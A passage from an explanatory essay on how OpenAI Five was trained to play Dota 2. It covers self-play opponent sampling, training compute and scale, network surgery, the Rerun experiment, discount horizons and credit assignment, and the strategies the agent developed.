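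Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that any such game can be split into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each agent has a skill level and the stronger agent wins, so beating the latest version means progress against all earlier ones too. In the cyclic part, every gain against some opponents comes with a loss against others. Cycles often arise when players move at the same time or cannot see everything, and both are true of Dota 2.

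OpenAI's precaution was to play 80% of training games against the latest version and 20% against past ones. It added the current version to the pool of past opponents after every ten versions. Each past opponent i had a quality score q_i, and the system picked it with probability

p_i = exp(q_i) / Σ exp(q_j)

A new entry started with the highest score in the pool. When the current agent lost to a past opponent, that opponent's score stayed the same. When the agent won, the score fell:

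q_i ← q_i − η/(N·p_i)

N is the number of past versions in the pool, and η was 0.01. Dividing by p_i corrects for the system picking some opponents more often than others. An opponent half as likely to be picked loses twice as much score per defeat, so on average each score falls at a rate that depends only on how often the agent beats that opponent.

To calculate the effect for rock-paper-scissors, suppose the agent now always plays scissors and the pool contains one past version for each throw, all starting with equal scores. The table shows the share of games against past opponents that each version would be expected to get, counting a tie as a win half the time.

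| Past version | Agent's win rate | Share at the start | After 300 games | After 900 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | 100% | 33% | 19% | 4% |
| Always scissors | 50% | 33% | 31% | 18% |
| Always rock | 0% | 33% | 51% | 79% |

The rock version, which the agent has forgotten how to beat, comes to dominate the pool and accounts for about 16% of all training games. The agent loses those games, so training pushes it to relearn how to beat rock. Once the agent can beat an opponent, the system picks that opponent less and less often.

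This discourages forgetting but doesn't prevent it. If the latest version plays paper and every past opponent plays rock, always playing scissors still wins 80% of games. No single throw can beat all three strategies. But a Dota 2 agent can observe its opponents and respond during the game, so one network can keep answers to several strategies at once, provided that it keeps meeting them.

Berner and colleagues did not publish a test of the 80/20 split, but a smaller OpenAI project had compared ways of choosing opponents. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated bodies to wrestle and then matched them against one another. Humanoid wrestlers trained only against the latest version won 25% of their matches on average, while those trained against opponents from the more recent half of training won 63%. Among four-legged wrestlers,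 those trained only against the latest version again had the lowest win rate, 34%, and those trained against opponents drawn equally from the whole history had the highest, 50%.

Drawing from the whole history worked less well for the humanoids, at 35%. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the earliest humanoids could not stand up and lost within a few steps, so beating them taught the agent little. OpenAI Five avoided this problem by using quality scores, which made old versions rare opponents once the agent beat them reliably. OpenAI could also follow training by tracking the share of games played against each past version. When the agent improved quickly, almost all of these games were against recent versions, and when progress slowed, they were spread over a much longer period.

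Similar methods remain in use. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls forgetting a well-known problem of self-play and recommends sampling past opponents based on their results, favoring the harder ones.

Whenever OpenAI changed the network's inputs or size, a process it called surgery, it also had to convert all the opponents stored in the pool. A conversion that damaged their play would have left the agent training against permanently weakened versions of itself.

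All the pool's members also came from the same training run, a limit that better scoring could not remove. Bansal and colleagues found that policies could overfit to opponents from their own run. When they trained three humanoid policies together from different random starting points, the best of them clearly beat the best policy trained by ordinary self-play, although four-legged wrestlers gained little. OpenAI Five had no opponents from outside its own run, and its main source of further variety was randomised games. A human team could still use a strategy that no earlier version had played.

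## How much of the result came from scale?

OpenAI Five had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 by the time it beat OG, according to OpenAI. A person who played eight hours a day for ten years would play a little over three years in total. The published settings are consistent with OpenAI's figure. About seven million updates, each on between 983,040 and 3,145,728 timesteps, come to between 29,000 and 94,000 years. The run lasted ten months, but training was active for only about 180 days because of restarts and returns to earlier versions, so OpenAI Five played roughly 250 years of Dota 2 per day of training.

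### What the compute figure counts

Berner and colleagues estimate that training had used 770 ± 50 PFLOP/s-days by the OG match and 820 ± 50 by 22 April, when OpenAI turned the system off. One PFLOP/s-day is the work of a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day, so 770 of them come to about 6.7 × 10²² operations. To get the total, they split the run into segments at each major surgery or change of batch size, and for each segment calculated

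number of versions × 32 updates per version × number of GPUs × operations per GPU per update

This calculation covers only the optimizer GPUs, which made up roughly 30% of the cost of the run. The GPUs used to choose actions accounted for another 30%, the CPUs that ran the games for 30%, and supporting machines for the remaining 10%. The figure also leaves out side experiments and everything before the run began on 30 June 2018, so it excludes the training of the version that beat amateurs earlier that month. The starting point is partly arbitrary. If OpenAI had restarted from random parameters after five months, the published figure would have been smaller, even though the same machines would have done the same work.

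The scale was unusual for its time. Compared with AlphaGo, OpenAI Five used batches 50 to 150 times larger and a network 20 times larger, and it trained for 25 times as long. The team saw early on that more computing power kept helping. Greg Brockman said in a 2018 Quartz article that they had kept expecting the gains to run out, but "we never seemed to hit a wall".

That impression did not come from a controlled test, because the team was improving other things at the same time. In 2017, OpenAI wrote that its one-on-one bot had improved through new features and better algorithms as well as scaling. After the OG match, it attributed its progress since the defeats at The International to eight times more training compute. But in the eight months between those events, it had also enlarged the network, added inputs and given the policy new actions.

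### Changing a network without starting again

Training for ten months was difficult because the task kept changing. Valve released new versions of Dota 2, and OpenAI added heroes, items and inputs. OpenAI moved to another version of the game just eight days before the OG match. To handle such changes, it edited the trained network, a process called surgery, where most researchers would train a new one. It did this more than twenty times, or about once every two weeks.

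In the simplest case, the edited policy π̂ had to give every action the same probability as the old policy π did:

π̂(o) = π(o) for every observation o

Widening a layer shows how this works. Suppose one layer turns its input x into y = W₁x + B₁, and the next turns y into z = W₂y + B₂, where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and B₁ and B₂ are constants. To add units to the first layer, OpenAI gave them random incoming weights and constants, and set their outgoing weights to zero:

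Ŵ₁ = [W₁ ; random]  B̂₁ = [B₁ ; random]  Ŵ₂ = [W₂ , 0]

For example, suppose two existing units output 3 and −1, and the next layer multiplies them by 2 and 1. Leaving out the constant, the result is 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5. If a new unit outputs 0.7, the next layer multiplies it by 0, so the result is still 5.

Training can then make the new unit useful. The gradient for its outgoing weight is proportional to its output, 0.7, so the weight moves away from zero if that improves the policy. If its incoming weights and constant were also zero, the unit would output 0, all its weights would have zero gradient, and it would stay useless. The random values also make the new units differ from one another. Units that started identical would receive identical updates and stay identical.

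OpenAI added new inputs the same way. When it added timers showing when neutral creeps and runes would next appear, it connected them with weights of zero, so they didn't affect the network's output until training changed those weights. Removing an input was harder because the network had come to depend on it, so OpenAI usually left obsolete inputs in place and fixed them at constant values.

The LSTM was harder to enlarge without changing the agent's behavior. Its units feed their outputs back into the same layer at the next step, so randomly connected new units would disturb the old units' memory. If all the new weights were zero, the new units would remain identical throughout training. When OpenAI doubled the LSTM from 2,048 to 4,096 units, it therefore used small random weights, choosing the largest scale that did not noticeably lower the agent's rating. In principle, zeroing only the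 connections from the new units to the rest of the network would have preserved the policy exactly, but Berner and colleagues do not discuss this option.

New actions caused a different problem. A script originally decided when a dead hero should buy its way back into the game. When OpenAI first gave this decision to the network, the network's choices were worse than the script's. Both teams in every training game now misused buybacks, so the agent began to adapt its whole strategy to such games, and its skill fell. OpenAI solved this by slowly raising the share of training games in which the network controlled buybacks from 0% to 100%. If the agent's rating dropped, OpenAI went back and raised the share more slowly.

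After changing the network's shape, OpenAI also kept the learning rate at zero for several hours. This gave the optimizer, Adam, time to adjust the running averages of past gradients that it uses to scale its steps.

### Rerun

Surgery let OpenAI avoid repeated restarts, but the edited network might still have been worse than a fresh one. To find out, OpenAI trained its second agent, Rerun, from scratch, starting on 18 May 2019. The paper gives the end date as 12 June in the main text and 12 July in the appendix. The July date is almost certainly right, because the main text also gives Rerun's duration as two months, and the appendix lists a learning rate change on day 42.

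| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization compute | 770 ± 50 PFLOP/s-days by the OG match | 150 ± 5 PFLOP/s-days |
| Amount of play | about 45,000 years | about 7,200 years by day 42 |
| Timesteps per batch | 1.0 to 3.1 million | 1.0 million |
| Network | grew from 43 to 159 million parameters | full size from the start |

The 7,200 years follow from 54,000 versions, with 32 updates per version and 983,040 timesteps per update. Rerun's TrueSkill rating reached 210 on day 13, 232 on day 20, 245 on day 33 and 258 on day 42, passing the 254 of the version that beat OG. By the end, Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. OpenAI stopped the run there, although Berner and colleagues believe it would have kept improving.

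Rerun's opponents in these tests were other programs, mostly versions of OpenAI Five saved during its training, and the published list of major matches has no games between Rerun and people. Its win rate is therefore strong evidence that it was better than OpenAI Five, but only indirect evidence of how it would have done against OG.

If 150 PFLOP/s-days were enough to train a stronger agent, about four fifths of the 770 PFLOP/s-days behind the OG win went into the project's development. OpenAI Five spent months learning older versions of the game, started with a smaller network, and trained under experimental settings that the team later dropped. This was not simply waste, since it produced the code and settings that Rerun started with. But knowing how to set up the training made as much difference as a fivefold increase in compute.

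Restarting after every change would have taken far more time and compute. OpenAI calculated that twenty restarts, each followed by two months of training, would have taken 40 months. If each run had used as much compute as Rerun, the total would have been 3,000 PFLOP/s-days. Berner and colleagues call this a naive comparison, because the team would probably have made fewer changes if each had meant starting again. They also found that surgery had a lasting drawback, since OpenAI Five levelled off at a lower skill level than Rerun reached.

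Training from scratch also had a disadvantage. The original agent had trained for five months before OpenAI added the item Divine Rapier. Rerun had access to it from the start and could fall into a self-reinforcing decline once its heroes used it. When OpenAI repeated the experiment with the item banned, the rating kept rising. The order in which an agent encounters the parts of a game can therefore matter, even if the final game is the same.

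### What larger batches bought

OpenAI also tested scale more directly, by changing the batch size in week-long runs. It measured the speedup to a given rating T as

speedup(T) = versions the baseline needed to reach T / versions the larger run needed to reach T

The baseline used 64 optimizer GPUs and batches of 122,880 timesteps. For larger batches, OpenAI increased all the groups of machines together, so the system produced more data instead of reusing it. With batches eight times as large, the size used for Rerun, the agent reached a rating of 175 about 2.5 times as fast as the baseline.

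With eight times as many machines, training reached the same rating in 40% of the time but took 3.2 times as much computation. Berner and colleagues estimate that with the smaller batch, Rerun would have needed at least five months instead of two. OpenAI Five's batches were up to three times larger than Rerun's, so part of its compute probably shortened training rather than making the agent more skilled.

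Larger batches may help more later in training. They sped up progress to a rating of 175 more than progress to 100, and 175 is far below professional level. OpenAI also used the same learning rate for every batch size, which may have limited the benefit of larger batches. The runs lasted only about a week, so they do not show whether the smaller system would eventually have reached the same level or stopped below it.

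### Scaling laws

A better test of scale would train and compare many complete agents of different sizes. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) did this for several tasks, including one-on-one Dota 2. It first needed a suitable measure of performance, because game scores often rise unevenly with skill. In StarPilot, a simple shooting game, an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10, but not much more to score 15 or 20.

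They therefore replaced the score with the smallest amount of compute that a network of any size needs to reach it. They call this intrinsic performance, I, and found that it approximately follows

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

Here N is the number of parameters and E is the number of steps the agent plays. The other symbols are constants fitted for each task. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the agent plays more. If either N or E is too small, its term stays large and limits performance, however much the other increases.

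For Dota 2, Hilton and colleagues varied the LSTM from 8 to 4,096 units and trained for 13.6 to 82.6 billion steps. The best network size for a given budget grew as compute to the power of 0.76. With ten times the compute, the best network would be about 5.8 times as large and train for about 1.7 times as many steps. They warn against relying on the exact exponent, partly because they did not tune a separate learning-rate schedule for each budget. Careful measurements for language models give an exponent of about 0.5, and Hilton and colleagues could not rule out that the same value holds in every domain.

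Skill in one-on-one Dota 2 also rose predictably with compute. Each doubling added roughly the same number of TrueSkill points, except at the highest ratings, where the trend no longer fitted well. Hilton and colleagues suspect that this family of networks has a maximum rating. Their results support OpenAI's view that an existing algorithm keeps improving with scale, but they come from a smaller game and much shorter training. By day 42, Rerun had played about twenty times as many steps as their longest run.

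Making the network larger did not remove the need for huge amounts of play. Hilton and colleagues extrapolated their scaling law to an infinitely large LSTM and crudely estimated that a person would need 50 to 500 hours to play as well as this network would after 5 billion steps. By their estimate, people need 100 to 1,000 times less play, though they start with much relevant knowledge and the networks started with none.

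Delayed rewards are one reason reinforcement learning needs so much data. To isolate their effect, Hilton and colleagues used a task in which the agent labels handwritten digits and gets its reward immediately. They then made the algorithm spread credit for each reward over a longer and longer span of earlier actions, none of which had affected it. For long spans, the number of steps needed to reach 99% accuracy grew roughly in proportion to the span. A network learning one-on-one Dota 2 needed about 2,000 times as much training as a network of the same size learning the digit task with the shortest span. Delayed reward is a plausible cause of much of this gap, although the tasks differ in many other ways.

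OpenAI had no such laws in 2018 and adjusted its settings by watching for plateaus in a single expensive run. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to small runs in StarPilot and Craftax, an exploration and survival game. The laws accurately predicted performance, the best use of compute and the best settings for runs with up to 100 times as much compute. Both games are single-player, so the agents did not face opponents that improved along with them.

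### Cheaper self-play since 2019

OpenAI said that scale was the fundamental improvement it had needed "for this problem", so a success with little compute in another game cannot refute that claim. Such successes can show how much of the compute was needed because of features specific to Dota 2. *Mastering Real-Time Strategy Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* argues that much of it was, because Dota 2 and StarCraft II are commercial games with many avoidable complications that increase the compute needed for training. It proposes using CodeCraft instead, a small strategy game built for programs to play, which an agent can learn in hours on a single GPU.

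Stratego provides the best evidence that superhuman play can now be cheap. It is a turn-based board game for two players, who can't see the ranks of each other's pieces until the pieces fight. In *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) reached a "vastly superhuman level" with their program, Ataraxos, for a few thousand dollars. Actu Alt Plus' *Stratego, l'IA Ataraxos bat le champion pour 8 000 dollars* (2026) puts the computing cost at under $8,000. According to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), Ataraxos won 15 games against the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer, lost one and drew four.

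OpenAI's bill must have been much larger. Rerun used about a million GPU-hours on 1,024 GPUs in its first 42 days. Even at an assumed price of ten cents per GPU-hour, that would have cost about $100,000, not counting the 51,200 CPUs.

Part of the difference is that Ataraxos searches through possible continuations before it moves, using a second network's estimates of which pieces the opponent is hiding. OpenAI Five's network had to produce good actions without searching. But Ataraxos also played 163 million games against itself, whereas Rerun's 7,200 years come to about 84 million games if each lasted 45 minutes. Each Stratego game took far less compute, because it has many fewer decisions and no elaborate game engine to run.

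A faster simulator made a similar difference in Generals.io, an online strategy game in which two players expand armies across a partly hidden grid. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka and Schmid used a modest budget to train an agent that took first place on a public ladder of more than 5,000 players. Their method was even simpler than OpenAI's in that it used no shaped rewards. According to their walkthrough, *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, the agent won 199 games and lost 70 against the two best human players. It trained for 260 billion timesteps, about 15% of what Rerun had used by day 42, on a simulator they had made 10,000 times faster.

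The two 2026 projects in games closer to Dota 2 have much weaker results. *Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop* (Voss, 2026) reports that a Reddit user called ToraxXx trained an agent on a single computer to win 90% of its games against Warcraft III's built-in "insane" opponent. That opponent sees the whole map and collects double income, but it is a fixed program, so beating it does not show that the agent could beat strong human players. OpenAI's agents surpassed the company's scripted bot early in training. The Warcraft agent also seems to have trained against the same opponent it was tested on, because ToraxXx kept adjusting the built-in AI's income during training so that the agent won about half its games.

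*Pluto*, a program for StarCraft: Brood War, is more ambitious. One network trained by self-play controls everything from the economy to individual fights, and it can play all three races. But it plays one-on-one, so it does not have to coordinate a team. It also chooses its opening from a list of named builds, based on its past results against each opponent. Its release page gives neither a training cost nor match results, so it does not yet show that a game this complex can now be mastered at low cost.

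Much of OpenAI's claim is therefore consistent with the Stratego and Generals.io results. Both systems learned from enormous amounts of self-play, but their games took much less compute to simulate. For Dota 2, Rerun remains the best guide to how much compute is needed. Its optimization alone took 150 PFLOP/s-days, and the team already knew what to train and how.

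## How did it learn to act for rewards that came minutes later?

OpenAI Five's training samples were only 16 steps long, or about 2.1 seconds of play. Backpropagation through time trains a recurrent network by tracing each error back through the earlier steps that contributed to it. Tracing errors through a 20,000-step game would take an enormous amount of memory, so OpenAI stopped after 16 steps, a method called truncated backpropagation. Yet OpenAI reported in June 2018 that its heroes gave up immediate gold to group up, attack towers and control more of the map.

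### Why researchers expected to need a hierarchy

OpenAI had expected to need hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an agent makes decisions on more than one timescale. In the best-known version, the options framework, a controller chooses an option, such as attacking the top tower. A lower-level policy then picks the individual actions until a stopping rule ends the option and the controller chooses again. OpenAI Five is a "flat" agent, meaning it has no controller and chooses every action separately.

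Options reduce the number of decisions a controller has to make in a long task. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) uses options that run for up to 128 steps. If each option ran for the full 128 steps, a 45-minute Dota 2 game would take about 160 decisions, roughly as many as a game of Go.

This could help with credit assignment. Suppose an action adds 1 to the eventual reward, and each later step randomly adds or subtracts a similar amount. After n steps, these random changes typically add up to about √n, so it takes roughly n examples to detect the action's effect. If the reward comes five minutes later, n is 2,250.

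Options could also help with exploration, which means trying enough different behaviour to find what works. If a reward depends on ten particular choices in a row, and a random policy has a one-in-eight chance of making each one, the policy will find the reward about once in a billion attempts. An option that already contains the right sequence replaces those ten choices with one.

More computing power can compensate for noise that grows linearly with the delay, but not for a search that gets exponentially harder. In a forum thread that gwern started about the June announcement, a reader linked to OpenAI's argument that the noise grows only linearly. Another reader then passed on a correction attributed to Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder. As that reader understood it, the noise grows exponentially with the difficulty of exploration, but self-play and intermediate rewards had kept it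 under control.

Irpan was most surprised by the long time horizon, which Irpan had expected to require something besides PPO. The announcement also changed Irpan's estimate of what limits AI progress, from half hardware and half software to about 60% hardware and 40% software.

### Discounting, horizon and half-life

The discount factor γ determines how much a delayed reward counts in training. A reward that arrives n steps later is multiplied by γⁿ. If an agent received a reward of 1 at every step forever, the discounted total would be

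1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1/(1 − γ)

This is the same total that an agent without discounting would get from 1/(1 − γ) steps. Multiplying by the length of a step, T, gives the horizon in game time:

H = T/(1 − γ)

OpenAI Five makes 7.5 decisions a second, so T, the time between decisions, is 0.133 seconds. A reward exactly one horizon away has about 37% of its full weight, and rewards beyond the horizon still count, but less.

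The half-life is the delay at which a reward counts half as much as an immediate one. Setting γⁿ = 1/2 gives

n = ln(1/2)/ln γ ≈ 0.693/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.998, n is 346 steps, or 46 seconds. The half-life is always about 69% of the horizon.

| γ | Horizon | Half-life | Weight of a reward five minutes away | Where OpenAI used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 67 s | 46 s | 1% | Start of the run described in June 2018 |
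| 0.99926 | 180 s | 125 s | 19% | Rerun, first 20 days |
| 0.99963 | 360 s | 250 s | 43% | Rerun, after that |
| 0.9997 | 444 s | 308 s | 51% | End of the run described in June 2018 |
| 1 − 1/6300 | 840 s | 582 s | 70% | OpenAI Five, final setting |

These horizons were long for the time. OpenAI calculated that the longest half-life was half a second in the original PPO paper and 4.4 seconds in *Rainbow*, a paper on Atari games. *Observe and Look Further* had reached 46 seconds, the half-life OpenAI's June run started with.

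Discounting can make sense even when winning is what matters. Schulman and colleagues, in their work on advantage estimation, treat the discount factor γ as a way to reduce noise when the real goal is the undiscounted total reward. A γ below 1 largely ignores effects that appear much more than 1/(1 − γ) steps later, where luck tends to obscure them. But more data can't correct this short-sightedness, because the distant effects are missing from the objective.

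*Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022) found the same trade-off on long puzzles, where PPO was often unstable with γ close to 1 and short-sighted with a lower γ. On a harder puzzle, another method beat PPO even on the discounted objective, so discounting was not PPO's only problem.

Matthews and colleagues tested PPO on NetHack, a dungeon game in which a successful run takes tens of thousands of turns. PPO's results improved as γ rose to 0.9995, a horizon of 2,000 steps, and collapsed above that. OpenAI Five's final horizon was 6,300 steps, or 840 seconds. This may have worked because its batches averaged out more noise and its rewards were frequent, but the two games differ too much to tell which mattered. OpenAI also raised the horizon gradually, starting the main run at 60 seconds, when the agent was still learning basic skills.

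### How a distant reward reaches an early action

A longer horizon makes distant rewards count, but the algorithm still has to connect them to the actions that led to them. OpenAI's advantage estimate covers only a short period. With λ = 0.95, its weights add up to 1/(1 − λ) = 20 steps, or 2.7 seconds. Berner and colleagues print this as "1/λ = 20", but 1/0.95 is about 1.05, so they must have meant 1/(1 − λ).

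The value function covers the rest, because it learns partly from its own estimates for later moments, a method called bootstrapping. In its simplest form, the target for the value of a state s is

V(s) ← r + γV(s′)

where r is the next reward and s′ is the next state.

Suppose a hero in its lane can either kill creeps for a reward of 2 or join its team. If it joins, the team groups up, marches and attacks a tower, earning a reward of 10 when the tower falls. There are no other rewards, and γ is 0.9. The value of being in the lane stays at 2, because the hero has so far mostly killed creeps, and the other values start at zero. After each successful attack, the algorithm updates the value of each state after the lane, using the old value of the next state. The advantage of joining is then 0.9 × V(grouped) − 2.

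| Towers destroyed so far | V(grouped) | V(marching) | V(attacking) | Estimated advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 9 | 10 | −2.0 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 | +5.3 |

At first, the algorithm discourages the hero from joining its team, because the hero gives up 2 and moves to a state that seems worthless. After the third tower, the estimated value of the grouped state reflects the value of the attack, and the advantage of joining becomes positive, even though each calculation covers only one step. Bootstrapping works only if the policy continues to explore, because the hero has to keep joining its team while the estimated advantage is still negative.

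In the real system, each update moved the value function only part of the way to its target, but the estimates spanned about 20 steps instead of one. Five minutes of play is about 112 such stretches. Even if each stretch took a thousand updates to learn, the total would be 112,000 of the roughly seven million updates in the whole run. The network could also generalise. If it learned that five heroes near an undefended tower are usually about to earn a reward, its estimate would also rise in similar situations it had never seen.

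OpenAI used the same approach to predict which team would win, which is known only in the last 34-second segment of a game. For every earlier segment, the training target was the network's own prediction at the end of the segment. In a 45-minute game, information about the result has to pass back through about 80 segments. Berner and colleagues found that the predictions became reasonably accurate, and Rerun could already tell promising situations from bad ones after 5,000 versions. This is good evidence that bootstrapping can carry information across a whole game, although predicting a win is easier than working out which action caused it.

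Bootstrapping can also carry errors backwards. If every update in the example set its target 1 too high, V(attacking) would be 11 instead of 10, V(marching) would be 10.9 instead of 9, and V(grouped) would be 10.8 instead of 8.1. In a longer chain, the total error could approach 1/(1 − γ) times the error of one update. This limit is 10 times in the example, but 6,300 times with OpenAI Five's final discount factor. Updates that span 20 steps would reduce the limit for OpenAI Five to about 315 times.

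Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) found in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* that such errors can stop an agent from improving however much data it has. They trained standard algorithms on up to a billion steps of data from four difficult simulated robot tasks. None solved all four, and using networks up to 35 times larger did not fix the problem.

To look for the cause, they tested Q-learning on a simulated combination lock, in which the agent had to choose correctly between two actions at every position and returned to the start after a mistake. As they lengthened the lock from 256 to 4,096 positions, the version that bootstrapped after every step got worse faster than one that bootstrapped every 64 steps. Methods that shortened the horizon, either by adding up rewards over several steps before bootstrapping or by using a hierarchy, also did much better on the robot tasks.

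These results are evidence against concluding from OpenAI's success that scale generally overcomes long delays. But Park and colleagues trained their agents on fixed datasets, whereas OpenAI Five constantly played new games. If its value function overrated a situation, the policy would steer play toward that situation, and the worse-than-expected results would help correct the estimate. OpenAI also made long delays easier to handle by having the agents act only on every fourth frame and by using advantage estimates that spanned many steps.

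### What the LSTM's memory adds

Each hero's LSTM carried its hidden state forward through the entire game, so an early event could affect an action many minutes later. But truncation stopped the gradients after 16 steps, so the network had no direct way to learn that a fact from minute ten would be useful in minute twelve.

The network could still learn to remember for longer than two seconds, because an LSTM applies the same parameters at every step, and these control how much of each stored value to keep. If the network learns to keep 99.9% of a value per step, 98% is left after 16 steps and 41% after two minutes. If it keeps only 99% per step, 85% is left after 16 steps but almost nothing after two minutes. Both settings may work well enough within a training sample, so the network can learn long memory from short samples but isn't guaranteed to.

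The value function also trained the network to remember, because it used the LSTM's output and its target included rewards minutes away. Suppose an enemy has just used a powerful spell that takes two minutes to recharge. Remembering this immediately improves the estimate of future reward, so the error that trains the network to store it falls within the same 16 steps.

Raiman and colleagues hypothesised that the LSTM's memory was one of the only things that could keep a hero's actions consistent over longer periods. The observations probably helped too. They included the last known positions of hidden enemies, and the positions of five heroes halfway to a tower are alone a strong cue to keep going. Berner and colleagues did not publish a comparison with a network without memory, so it is unclear how much the LSTM contributed.

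### The horizon experiment

OpenAI tested whether longer horizons helped. It took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and resumed its training with several horizons, including 180 seconds as a baseline. It then measured how often each new version beat the original agent. The win rate rose with the horizon up to the longest values OpenAI tried, between 6 and 12 minutes, although each further increase helped less.

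OpenAI started from a skilled agent because it did not expect an unskilled one to plan far ahead. A team that can't yet win a fight gains little from a strategy that depends on winning one five minutes later.

Counting later rewards more heavily produced a stronger player. Berner and colleagues conclude that the algorithm could accurately assign credit for rewards 6 to 12 minutes away and learn actions that maximise them. The results don't establish this, because part of the improvement could have come from a better objective. A win earned a reward of 5. Ten minutes before the end of a game, a 180-second horizon reduces this to about 0.18, while a 720-second horizon reduces it to about 2.2. The longer horizon therefore gives actions that help to win the game much more weight relative to gold and kills, even if the algorithm is no better at tracing the effects of any one action.

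Rerun's results suggest that the longest horizons were not essential. Its horizon was 180 seconds until day 20, when its TrueSkill rating was already 232. OpenAI then raised the horizon to 360 seconds, and Rerun later passed the 254 rating of the version that beat OG. Berner and colleagues therefore list the increase from 360 to 840 seconds among the changes that were "ultimately not important".

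Rerun surpassed OpenAI Five with a six-minute horizon, which fits the diminishing returns in the horizon experiment. A longer horizon might still have helped. OpenAI had planned to raise Rerun's to 840 seconds as well but stopped the run first, and Berner and colleagues expected the increase to help Rerun keep improving.

### How far ahead did it have to look?

A long discount horizon can train a purely reactive policy, one that does no planning, to behave as if it were looking ahead. The discount factor affects training, and OpenAI Five did not use it while playing OG. In the tower example, training makes the hero more likely to join its team, and the hero can do so without representing the tower or the steps leading to it. Raiman and colleagues investigated whether OpenAI Five's hidden state also contained plans.

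The gap between actions and rewards was also much shorter than a whole game. Berner and colleagues say they added intermediate rewards to simplify credit assignment. Each hero received a total of 2.25 for destroying an outermost enemy tower, two thirds of it gradually as the tower lost health. A last hit was worth about 0.4 in all to the hero that made it. Even with γ at 0.998, a reward of 2.25 one minute away is worth 0.91 now, more than two last hits. Passing up a little gold to attack a tower therefore did not require a horizon of many minutes.

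OpenAI also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of game time, because heroes earn far more late in the game. For a reward of fixed size, such as the one for a tower, this works like a second discount and shortens the final horizon from 840 seconds to about 490.

OpenAI's example of long-term behaviour is ambiguous too. In June 2018, OpenAI described grouping up to attack towers as a sacrifice of immediate gold for later control of the map. Berner and colleagues later reported that at one stage the agents kept all five heroes together in one lane. They called this a local optimum with higher short-term but lower long-term reward, because the team lost the resources in the other lanes. Grouping up can be a good long-term choice or a short-sighted one depending on the moment, so the behaviour alone is weak evidence of a long horizon.

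To discourage the habit, OpenAI assigned heroes to particular lanes in training games and penalised them for leaving. These assignments had little benefit in a later test, which suggests that the agents might have learned to spread out without them.

In gwern's thread, one reader suspected that the system worked mainly because of the intermediate rewards. gwern disagreed, because OpenAI's one-on-one bot had also learned from winning and losing alone, though more slowly. OpenAI later had a similar result with five heroes. Intermediate rewards were therefore not necessary for learning, but all the agents that beat professionals were trained with them.

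More recent work suggests that hierarchy may help mainly with exploration, rather than with learning from distant rewards as researchers had expected. In NetHack, Matthews and colleagues' hierarchical agent beat flat PPO, but changing its controller's time horizon made little difference. Even with a controller discount factor close to 0.99, the agent outperformed PPO with a discount factor of 0.9995. They attribute the advantage to better exploration, since the controller could combine several reward functions and change the mixture during a game. OpenAI Five had other aids to exploration, including frequent rewards, randomised games and opponents that improved along with it, which may be why it could do without a hierarchy.

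## Which strategies emerged, and did the agent plan them?

OpenAI Five's heroes wandered aimlessly at first. After several hours of training, according to OpenAI's June 2018 announcement, they were spreading out into lanes, killing creeps for gold (which players call farming) and fighting over the middle of the map. After several days, they were trying to steal the enemy's bounty runes, which give gold to whoever picks them up, and moving between lanes to gain an advantage. With further training, they began using the five-hero push, in which the whole team attacks a tower together.

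The program developed good strategy before it had fully learned the basic skills. In June 2018, the commentator Blitz estimated that its last-hitting was about the median for Dota players, but its choice of objectives already matched a common professional strategy.

### The best-known examples

A team's carry normally farms in its safe lane. OpenAI Five repeatedly gave up its own safe lane in exchange for control of the enemy's, which moved the fighting to the side of the map that was harder for the enemy to defend. Professional teams had adopted this trade only in the previous few years. Blitz said he learned it after eight years of play, when Team Liquid, a professional team, told him about it.

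OpenAI Five also gave its supports a lot of gold and experience early in the game instead of saving them for the carry. This made the team's damage peak sooner, and the program used the advantage to win fights and finish the game quickly.

Creep blocking is a smaller trick in which a hero walks in front of its own creeps to slow them down, so that they meet the enemy's creeps closer to the hero's tower, where farming is safer. OpenAI had taught its one-on-one bot to do this with a special reward. Later, a team member left a two-against-two model training while he was on vacation, and it learned creep blocking without any such reward.

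Berner and colleagues describe several ways the final agent played differently from people. People are often cautious when their hero is low on health, but OpenAI Five attacked with weakened heroes and seemed to judge very well when the risk was worth taking. It moved heroes between areas of the map more often than people do. It also readily used up items and slow-recharging spells, which people tend to save for a better opportunity.

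### How the style changed

Berner and colleagues call OpenAI Five's playstyle "difficult to analyze rigorously", and their account of it summarises comments from human players. Early in training, OpenAI Five favoured large group fights over collecting resources for later. It could win in under 20 minutes if it gained an early advantage. If the enemy avoided early fights, it fell far behind and could not recover, often losing after more than 45 minutes.

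As the agents improved, they gave more of the resources to their strongest heroes, as human teams do. They still relied on large fights when ahead, but avoided fighting and gathered gold when behind.

The lengths of the major matches fit this account. In August 2018, OpenAI Five's three wins took 17 to 25 minutes, and its five losses took 36 to 52. In October, two of its three wins against Team Lithium took more than 48 minutes, so by then it could win a long game against professionals. The comparison is rough because the opponents were different and all three August wins ended early when the human team surrendered.

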